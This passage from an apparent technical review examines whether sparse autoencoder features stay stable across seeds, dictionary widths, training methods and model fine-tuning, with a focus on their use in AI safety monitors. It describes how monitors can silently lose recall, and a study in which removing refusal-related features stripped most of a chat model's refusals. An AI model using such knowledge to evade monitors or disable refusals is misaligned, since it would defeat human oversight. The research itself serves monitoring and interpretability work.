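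For the remaining features, Leask and colleagues linked every pair above the threshold and exchanged whole groups of linked features. Some groups showed ordinary splitting. In others, one feature in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as if it combined them. In the team's example of coloured shapes, a small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have nine features, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. A monitor for "blue" would then have to follow three features, none of which means just "blue".

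The second method tests whether features can be broken down. The team trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of size 3,072.

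The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the features in large ones are combinations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that stitching applies a cut-off to a continuous range of cosines, and that the meta-SAE reconstructs directions without testing activations or interventions. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in those directions. Absorption could also produce the Einstein result, since a narrow feature that has absorbed "scientist" will contain that direction even if the model represents Einstein separately.

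Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width is right and that users should try several for their task. Their detection tests support this. When they trained classifiers on the single best feature at each width for eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset.

### Features that survive every increase

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that a growing dictionary finds the most common ones first and keeps them. They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

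They call a feature persistent if one-to-one matching at the usual threshold of 0.7 pairs it with a feature in every larger dictionary they trained. The table gives their results at three widths. The last column shows how many features matched for the Gemini model when only the seed changed.

| Width | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched under a new seed, Gemini |
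|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The test is stricter for smaller dictionaries, because a feature in the smallest one had to reappear in eight larger ones, while a feature at width 32,768 had to reappear in only two. The seed column helps to separate the effect of a new seed from the effect of width. At width 512, 8% of features disappeared when only the seed changed, while 41% failed to persist across widths, so the change of width accounts for most of the loss. At width 32,768, 45% disappeared with a new seed alone, and requiring a match in two larger dictionaries raised the loss only to 52%.

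Peng and colleagues also matched features by how similarly they fired on about 89 million texts, which is closer to what a monitor needs. At width 4,096, 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted by this measure.

Their theory explains why common features should do better. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. A near-optimal dictionary of width $m$ is guaranteed to contain feature $i$ if

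$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, the feature must be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. The guarantee also requires the right number of active features. If frequencies fall off as $1/j^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the width, so making the dictionary four times wider merely doubles it. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem promises. In the trained dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, frequency predicted whether a feature would persist with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. A safety feature that rarely fires in the training text is therefore a poor candidate for persistence.

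The theory also predicts that a broad feature damaged by splitting can return when the dictionary grows further. The team observed this with words beginning with "a". The table shows the share of words with each of four beginnings that the best "a" feature detected at three dictionary widths.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
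| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, most of those words instead activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary had both the narrow features and a broad one without large gaps, but it also used 128 active features per text, compared with 32 in the two smaller dictionaries. When the team used 128 at every width they retested, the dip disappeared, so too few active features may be the main cause of splitting. However, at width 4,096, using 128 also reduced the share of persistent Gemini features from 72.6% to 58.7%.

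Splitting therefore doesn't show that the broad concept is missing from the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches the same conclusion differently, arguing that dictionary learning splits hierarchies even when the network represents them.

There is little evidence yet that the features used by language-model monitors would persist to a similar degree. Embedding models produce one vector per text, whereas a monitor usually reads the residual stream token by token. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studied a model trained on chemical structures and found that over 80% of a smaller dictionary's features reappeared in a larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. That result applies only to early layers.

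### A monitor through a change of width

In this invented example, a monitor uses one feature to detect requests to make weapons. It catches 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and raises 10,000 false alarms on 1,000,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. The team then trains a wider dictionary, and the feature splits into three, for explosives, firearms and poisons. These catch 450, 270 and 180 of the harmful requests, with no overlap, and each raises 6,000 false alarms.

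| Monitor | Recall | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old broad feature | 90% | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Nearest match only (explosives) | 45% | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Alarm if any of the three fires | 90% | 18,000 | 1.8% |
| Any of the three, with higher thresholds | 81% | 10,000 | 1.0% |

If the team keeps only the nearest match, recall falls by half. The false-positive rate improves, so a dashboard that counts false alarms would show nothing wrong. Combining all three features restores recall but produces more false alarms. There would be 6,000 if the features all misfire on the same messages and 18,000 if they misfire on different ones. In that worst case, reviewers would go from about 12 alarms per real case to 21. Raising the thresholds brings the false-positive rate back to 1% but lowers recall. The table is based on the assumption that a tenth of the cases caught would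 be lost.

Absorption would be harder to notice. Suppose instead that the broad feature survives but stops firing on poisons. Recall would fall from 90% to 72% overall, and to zero for poisons. The feature's direction could still match the old one perfectly, and a test set with few poison requests would barely show the loss.

Searching the new dictionary for similar directions may not find the missing pieces either. In Peng and colleagues' dictionary of width 2,048, the feature for "ab" was a mixture of about 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". If those two directions are nearly perpendicular, the "ab" feature's cosine with the broad "a" feature is only about 0.4, well below the usual threshold. The "short" feature's cosine with the S probe was even lower, at 0.12. The team would do better to run labelled harmful requests through the new dictionary and check which features fire on requests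 that the old feature caught but its match misses.

### Nested dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few features for two correlated concepts mixes some of one into the feature for the other. In a test where the dictionary had only one feature, the second concept appeared in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The learned feature pointed about a quarter as strongly towards the second concept as towards the first.

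The same problem affects teams that extend an old dictionary instead of training a new one. The researchers added 64 features to existing SAEs and continued training, with an unextended copy as a control. The old features' directions shifted along the new features' directions more than chance would explain. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the widest they tested.

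Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep broad and narrow features together. The training loss adds up the rebuilding errors of several dictionaries, each contained in the next:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild every activation without help from the rest, which pushes them towards broad concepts. If the feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily", the smallest dictionary would have no Lily feature to make up for it, and its error would rise.

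On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits active features across a batch of tokens. The nested dictionary needed an average of one feature per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained slightly less of the variation in activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the nested design's scores on most tests improved or stayed level, while those of other designs often fell.

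Absorption does not disappear entirely in nested dictionaries. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained nested dictionaries with 20 active features per token. On a scale where higher means less absorption, these scored 86.1 on Pythia-160M and 90.8 on Gemma 2 2B. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." raised the scores to 88.5 and 94.6 by breaking up combinations that usually occur together. With 80 or 160 active features on Gemma, where scores were already about 99, the replacement lowered them slightly. Probes on raw activations still did better on unfamiliar data.

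Nesting also brings back the mixing problem, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found more mixing in nested SAEs than in ordinary ones. Changing how much each level counts in the loss improved the balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

Google DeepMind adopted nested training for its newer public collection, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The collection covers the Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million features, and includes extra seeds for some settings. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that DeepMind used the nested loss to reduce absorption.

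A nested dictionary also makes some changes of size harmless. If the features have fixed thresholds, a monitor that reads only the first 2,048 gives the same scores whether the team uses 2,048 features or all 65,536. But this works only up to the largest size in the original training run. A wider dictionary requires new training, and the nested loss doesn't tie the new features to the old ones.

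## Can better training make dictionaries repeatable?

Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M that changing the seed in ordinary training can replace more than half of a dictionary's features. Researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting where features can point, fixing their order, improving the encoder or combining several runs. Several of these methods raise agreement between runs, but part of the reported gain comes from giving every run the same starting point or from dropping the features least likely to reappear.

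Some instability comes from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of their features with one trained on 500 million, by the strict count that compares both detectors and directions. At 50 million tokens the share was 29%, although reconstruction had improved little. More data helps only up to a point, since the unstable share of features in GPT-2 dictionaries levelled off near 8%.

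### Features made from data points

In an ordinary SAE, training can point a feature in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restricted this freedom by building each direction from real activations. With one feature per row, their dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 reference points, each the centre of a cluster of activations. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of reference points. The term $\Lambda$ lets each feature move a short distance $\delta$ away from that average. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

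The team tested the method on image models. On DINOv2, a model from Meta, matched features from two archetypal dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. The archetypal dictionaries explained 89.3% of the variation in the activations and the TopK ones 89.5%, so the method seemed to improve stability with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

### Runs that never separated

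Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability came from how the dictionaries were initialized. In the original code, each feature begins as exactly one of the reference points, and every run uses the same reference points, so two runs begin with identical dictionaries even if their seeds differ.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs end with similar dictionaries, from stabilization, where runs that start differently become more similar during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data favour particular features, because two runs that start with the same dictionary can end with similar ones if neither changes much.

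To test for stabilization, they trained pairs of dictionaries with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run. With the shared start, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries stayed at zero throughout training. With different random starts, it fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK dictionaries with random starts reached 0.17 over the same period, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence.

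They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the archetypal starting point without the restriction. The table shows the average distance between matched features in two runs and the share of variation explained. The image data came from DINOv2 and the text data from Pythia-160M.

| Training | Distance, images | Explained, images | Distance, text | Explained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
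| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

When the runs shared a starting point, they agreed more closely without the archetypal restriction. On text, the archetypal SAE was only slightly more repeatable than the ordinary SAE with a random start, and it explained 18 percentage points less of the variation. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

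The second part of the critique concerns the cosine measure. Activations often share a large common offset from zero, which makes unrelated features look similar. Among the reference points for images, the average cosine between two different points was 0.298, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. If the offset accounts for a share $q$ of each feature's squared length and the rest is perpendicular to it, a true cosine of $c$ appears as

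$$q + (1-q)\,c .$$

With $q = 0.3$, a true cosine of 0.54 would appear as 0.68. This distortion is substantial, but it could not by itself raise TopK's score to the archetypal score of 0.93, so the shared start is the more important objection. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation in the public code.

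Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The critique's experiments used default settings, pictures of rabbits and one layer of one language model, so the restriction might still help convergence elsewhere. The restriction may also have benefits besides convergence. In Fel and colleagues' test on collages of four objects, single archetypal features identified the objects in DINOv2's activations with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK features.

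### Keeping the seed or the old dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung's last experiment also tests the simplest remedy, starting every run from the same place. For ordinary SAEs, the shared start raised the average cosine of matched features from 0.57 to 0.93 on images and from 0.80 to 0.89 on text. It reduced explained variation by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Reusing a seed is less useful than this suggests. If the data, their order and the software are also unchanged, training returns the old dictionary, which the team could have kept. If the team changes the width, the same seed no longer gives the same starting weights. If it changes the data or the language model, the two runs start with the same weights but can diverge. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that their shared start worked because it placed features near dense regions of the data, so training had to move them less, an advantage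 that random starting weights lack.

The alternative is a warm start, in which a team copies the old dictionary's weights into the new run and continues training. Each feature keeps its position in the list, so a monitor can keep reading the same positions, and the old descriptions serve as a first guess at what the features mean. But the features themselves can still change, as they did when researchers extended existing SAEs. Operators can't detect such a change from the stored positions, so someone has to retest each feature the monitor uses.

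A warm start also hides which features the data support. A feature that only one random start in twenty would find could survive every warm-started retraining and look as reliable as one that every run finds. This may not matter to a monitor's owner, because an accidental feature is worth keeping if it detects a danger well on labelled examples. But its survival is not evidence that the language model uses that concept. To find out whether it does, the team would need several more runs from random starts.

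### Fixing the order of features

The ordered SAEs of Wang, Quach and colleagues take nested training further, so that the SAE has to rebuild each activation at every dictionary size instead of only a few. The loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\,\|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features and $p_\ell$ is the weight given to that size. Early features take part in almost every reconstruction, so training has a reason to put the most useful ones first.

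Wang, Quach and colleagues offer a proof that, when only one dictionary fits the data, minimising this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. The proof depends on a lemma that whatever minimises the combined loss also minimises the full dictionary's error, which is not true in general. Suppose there are two features with a cosine of 0.9, only one may be active at a time, and half of the data points lie along each, all with length 1. With the correct codes, the full dictionary makes no error, but the first feature alone misses half the points completely, so the average loss is 0.25 if both dictionary sizes count equally. Using the first feature for every point leaves an error of 0.19 on half of them at both sizes. The average loss is then 0.095, which is lower than with the correct codes even though the full dictionary's error is higher.

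The case for ordered SAEs thus rests on experiments. On the artificial data where they recovered the true features much better than ordinary SAEs, they also came closer to the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.02. Results on language models were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the earliest features were more stable than those of nested SAEs. Between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, nested SAEs with randomly chosen sizes became more stable, and they remained so over the whole dictionary. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly worse. Trends were similar on Pythia-70M with two collections of training text.

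### Better codes for each activation

Nelson and colleagues also tested their three changes to the TopK design on real activations. To calculate the penalty on overlapping features, they take the $2k$ features whose detectors respond most strongly to an activation and measure how far those directions are from being perpendicular. The changes had worked well together on artificial data, but here allowing negative values did most of the good:

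| Design | Error, Pythia-160M | Directions | Firing | Error, DINOv2 | Directions | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Also a penalty on overlap | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Also a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

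The scores for directions and firing use the same calculations as in the artificial tests. On Pythia-160M, two standard dictionaries shared about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. Allowing negative values raised this to about 31 but increased reconstruction error by 7%. The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both models and the least repeatable features. Nelson and colleagues infer that the training process is the remaining obstacle, because the encoder is expressive enough.

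Allowing negative values would also let a feature stand for one thing when positive and its opposite when negative, so a monitor that takes each feature's maximum over a passage would miss strong negative values. Classifier accuracy changed little in a standard test on Pythia-160M, from 0.909 with TopK to 0.906 with negative values.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, removed the encoder altogether. For each activation $x$, their method searches for the feature values $a$ that solve

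$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Da - b\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1 ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. The L1 penalty makes the values too small, so a second step keeps the same active features and refits their values without it. Training then updates the dictionary with those values held fixed, and penalises pairs of active features that are too similar.

A single pass through an encoder often gives poor feature values even when the dictionary is good, which is the reason for this change. In one artificial test, an L1 SAE learned directions with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones, but its feature values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true values. Solving for the values separately with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.975.

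Choi and colleagues compared their method with six kinds of SAE on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two image models, at three widths and three levels of sparsity. The average cosine between matched features' directions was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for the average SAE. The average correlation between their values was 0.78, compared with about 0.57. The improvement over the best SAE on each measure was smaller, at 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for values. Values matter more here because a monitor reads them. Reconstruction was about as good as with the SAEs.

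Duplicate features can inflate agreement. Without the penalty on similar features, the method scored 0.84 for directions on Pythia-160M, but 3,191 of the 12,288 features were near copies of others. That score fell once the team removed the copies. With the penalty, the method produced no duplicates and scored 0.81.

This method takes more computation because it runs an iterative search for every activation instead of one matrix multiplication, both during training and when the monitor is in use. The search also involves the whole dictionary, so a monitor cannot calculate only a few chosen features.

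The new method made features repeatable across seeds, but not across dictionary widths. In a small dictionary for the image model CLIP, it learned a feature for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as wide had six related features, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, and their cosine similarities to the original were 0.65 to 0.75. Ordinary L1 and TopK SAEs learned nearly the same retriever feature at both widths. Across all four models, the new method's repeatable features were more likely to have several counterparts in a wider dictionary. The method could therefore do more harm than good for a team that expects to enlarge its dictionary.

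### Combining several runs

Training several dictionaries together is another way to encourage agreement. In Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, the training loss for a group of $N$ SAEs includes the term

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - s_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the average cosine between each feature in SAE $i$ and its closest match in SAE $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also restarts an SAE if too many of its features are inactive early in training.

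The idea rests on a test with artificial data, in which features that two SAEs had in common were more likely to match true features (correlation 0.625). The SAEs also shared some features that matched nothing in the data, but these were rarely active. In a GPT-2 experiment with $k$ from 6 to 30, training five SAEs together rather than separately lowered reconstruction error by about 18% at $k = 6$ but raised it by about 9% at $k = 30$.

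These results do not show that the features are repeatable. The SAEs in a group agree partly because the loss rewards agreement, and the whole group could learn different features if retrained. A proper test would compare two separately trained groups, but the team did not report such a comparison. The method also requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

Combining dictionaries after training avoids this circularity, because the runs cannot influence one another. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an ensemble method by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) that pools the features of independently trained SAEs. Pooling ten dictionaries of 16,384 features each would give 163,840 features, many of them near copies of one another.

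Gerasimov and colleagues' own method keeps the dictionary at its original size. They pooled the features of several GPT-2 dictionaries, dropping any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then kept the 16,384 features that appeared in the most dictionaries and trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million more tokens.

They built such dictionaries from pools of 4 to 96 training runs. Even small pools gave a dictionary made up mostly of recurrent features, and the unstable share fell as they added runs. More runs also make the selection more reliable. With four runs, a feature that recurs in only 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of appearing in all three other dictionaries. With ten runs, its chance of appearing in all nine others is under 8%.

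The pooled dictionary explained essentially as much variation as an ordinary one given the same extra training; ordinary dictionaries of this kind explain about 89%. The pooled dictionary scored slightly better when a classifier could use only one feature (0.673 against 0.656) and when a language model predicted when features would fire from written descriptions of them (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly worse on two tests of removing features. By contrast, changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little made features more repeatable but reconstruction much worse.

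Pooling is the most convincing of these remedies for a team that can do several training runs, although the evidence comes from GPT-2 alone. Gerasimov and colleagues judged the pooled dictionary by how often its features appear in ordinary runs. A more direct test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them, which they did not report doing. The extra training made some of the selected features less repeatable, probably because the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

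### What happens to rare features

Any method that keeps only recurrent features is likely to drop rare ones, and average reconstruction would barely show the loss.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that penalizing the size of an SAE's weights raised the share of live features that returned across three seeds from under 2% to about 35% for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. At $k = 40$, one dictionary had 1,699 live features with the penalty and 16,384 without it. The number of features that returned therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

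The same paper describes an even stricter selection method by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025). After each training run, the method keeps the features that contribute most to predicting the next token and carries their frozen detectors into the next run. Only 197 of about 65,000 features persisted. A feature for a rare danger would contribute little to prediction on average, so this method would probably discard it.

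Other remedies may have milder versions of the problem. Archetypal SAEs use the centres of clusters as reference points, and a concept that appears in very few activations may not get its own cluster. Ordered SAEs favour common features by design. In the pooling method, a feature that appears in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, but it would probably rank too low to be kept.

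Better training can improve repeatability without shrinking the dictionary. Choi and colleagues' method left almost no dead or duplicate features, and on artificial data it recovered nearly all the true features even when some were far more common than others. However, the rarest feature in that test appeared in roughly one in 2,000 data points, while some features in real dictionaries fire less than once in a million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a method by Chen and colleagues (2025) that assigns features to groups with different target firing rates, which could reserve room for rare concepts.

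None of these studies reports whether features for rare dangers survive selection. Most of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to spelling and punctuation, so much of what selection removes may be useless to a monitor. A team can check by running labelled examples of the danger through all the source dictionaries before discarding any features. If the best feature appears in only one of them, the team doesn't have to add it to the new dictionary. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs only that feature's detector, so it can keep using the old one as long as the language model stays the same.

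## Does an old dictionary still describe an updated model?

A team that never retrains its dictionary avoids the problems of seed and width, but updating the language model can still make its monitor unreliable. The old dictionary may reconstruct the new activations accurately while its features fire on different inputs. A monitor depends on which inputs make the features fire, but most published tests measure reconstruction accuracy, which doesn't require labelled examples.

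### Rebuilding the new activations

In 2024, researchers tested three pairs of models, each with a base version trained only to predict text and a chat version made by training the base version further. They trained a dictionary on the middle layer of each version and then swapped the dictionaries. They replaced the chat model's activations with those rebuilt by each dictionary and measured the model's error in predicting the next token. For Mistral-7B, the base version's dictionary did almost as well as the chat version's own. The error was 1.70 with the model's original activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

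The swap failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B. The researchers attributed this to the difference between its base and chat weights, which was far larger than in other fine-tuned models. A developer can easily measure that difference before testing any monitor, and an unusually large one suggests that an old dictionary may not fit the updated model.

Even for the two successful pairs, the results exclude activations of extreme length, which the other version's dictionary reconstructed very badly. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and in Mistral's chat version nearly all of them were start-of-text markers or line breaks. They have little effect on an average, but a monitor that keeps each feature's maximum over a passage could base its score on a single badly encoded line break.

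*Feature Drift* extends the test to six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. The dictionaries were TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and $k = 100$, trained on the base models with web text. The team changed the text and the model separately. Moving from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variation by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the combined 7–8% loss would therefore have appeared on conversations even without a model update.

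Dictionaries trained on the chat versions did about 9% better than the old ones. The gap might have been larger with equal training data, because the new dictionaries had only a quarter as much. The Qwen2.5 models showed very little loss in any condition, and the team suggests this is because their base versions were already trained on a lot of conversation.

Even if a dictionary rebuilds a model's activations well, that is weak evidence that it still describes the model. Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation it needs, provides an extreme example. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B using Wanda, a method that spares weights that are large or receive strong input. Google's dictionary for the original model left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained before pruning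 and 2.4% afterwards. But the pruned model no longer worked, as its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen from 64 to about 34,000.

### Which features fire

The 2024 researchers explained their result by the similarity of the two versions' activations. *Feature Drift* argues that this explanation is incomplete. The team ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and found that, depending on the layer, the activations had a cosine below 0.9 on 13–17% of tokens. On those tokens they computed two measures. The explained ratio is

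$$ER = \frac{\|x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat}\|^2}{\|x_{chat} - x_{base}\|^2},$$

averaged over tokens, where $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the old dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary captures some of what changed. The intersection ratio is

$$IR = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|},$$

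where $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$ are the sets of features active on the same token in the two versions.

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active per token, that intersection ratio means the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them. The team concludes that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features and adds few new ones. They use the term "feature drift" for changes in when features fire.

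These figures describe only the tokens that changed most, so the overlap elsewhere is presumably higher. The TopK rule may also exaggerate the turnover, because a slight change in the activation can swap the weakest active features for others. The intersection ratio counts such a swap as heavily as the loss of a strong feature, although it would barely affect a monitor. An explained ratio of 0.7 also leaves much of the change unexplained, and some of the newly active features may only approximate something the old dictionary has no feature for.

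### The refusal features

The team's case study avoids some of these problems by looking at features with large differences in value. In both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the team compared each feature's average value on harmful instructions with its average on harmless ones, at the last token before the model's answer. They then listed the 64 features with the largest differences in each version. Only five features appeared on both lists. Two random lists would share about 0.06 features on average, so the lists are related, but most of their entries changed.

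Tillman and Mossing chose their monitor's features in nearly the same way. If a team had built such a monitor with the top 64 features on the base version of Gemma and kept it after chat training, the monitor would have lacked 59 of the features that best separated harmful from harmless instructions in the new version.

The monitor might still catch many harmful requests. A feature for explosives can keep firing on explosives but drop out of the top 64 only because other features have grown stronger. The overlap therefore shows that the old selection is no longer the best one, but not how much accuracy the monitor loses.

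The features that moved onto the list help produce refusals. Earlier work had found a single direction whose removal stops a chat model from refusing. The team approximated this direction with features from each list and removed the approximation from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the features chosen on the chat version, but only to about 70% with those chosen on the base version. A monitor meant to detect whether the model itself recognises a request as harmful would ideally read the features on the chat list, and choosing features before the update would miss nearly all of them.

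Some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompts. In the chat version, the last token before the answer belonged to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base version has no template, so the team used a plain line break instead. Because training and format changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

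Turning a base model into a chat model is a large update, and many later updates are smaller. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* trains a separate copy of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling. Throughout training, a frozen dictionary of 262,144 features encoded the activations on held-out examples of the same task. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and final models' activations, and between their full lists of feature values.

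| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations hardly seem to move, while the features in the late layer change a great deal. A cosine of 0.96 is less reassuring than it looks. If two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is

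$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$$

times as long as either one. A shift of that size can be larger than the whole contribution of a single feature, and it can push many features across their thresholds. A team that checks only the cosine between activations would therefore underestimate the effect on a dictionary monitor.

The change would have been much smaller for a monitor on layer 7 than for one on layer 22. The test text also resembled the training data, so features may have shifted less on a service's other traffic.

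Fine-tuning also disturbed features unrelated to the task. Among the late-layer features that switched on or off most readily, computer code features were the largest group after training on mathematics (five of 20) and on logical inference (four of ten), though these samples are tiny. The paper also offers weak evidence for its conclusion that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disturbs early layers. It counted 30 disturbed features at layer 7 and ten at layer 22, but its method lists ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so the counts reflect only how many directions it flagged. In the same training run, the cosine between feature values fell further at layer 22, which suggests that the later layer changed more.

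Developers can reduce this drift during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a penalty on adding or removing dictionary features while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images and text. The resulting model kept more of the original's active features than one trained with a standard penalty on the size of the change, but those features activated at different strengths. A monitor on such a model might keep the same features but need a new alarm threshold.

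### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of this training on mathematics problems, using a TopK dictionary of 12,288 features on layer 27 of 28.

The overlap between the features active in the original model and those active in the current one fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, so by the end about 28% of the features active in either version were active in only one. The unexplained share of the variation rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%, so a team watching the reconstruction error would have seen almost no sign of this change.

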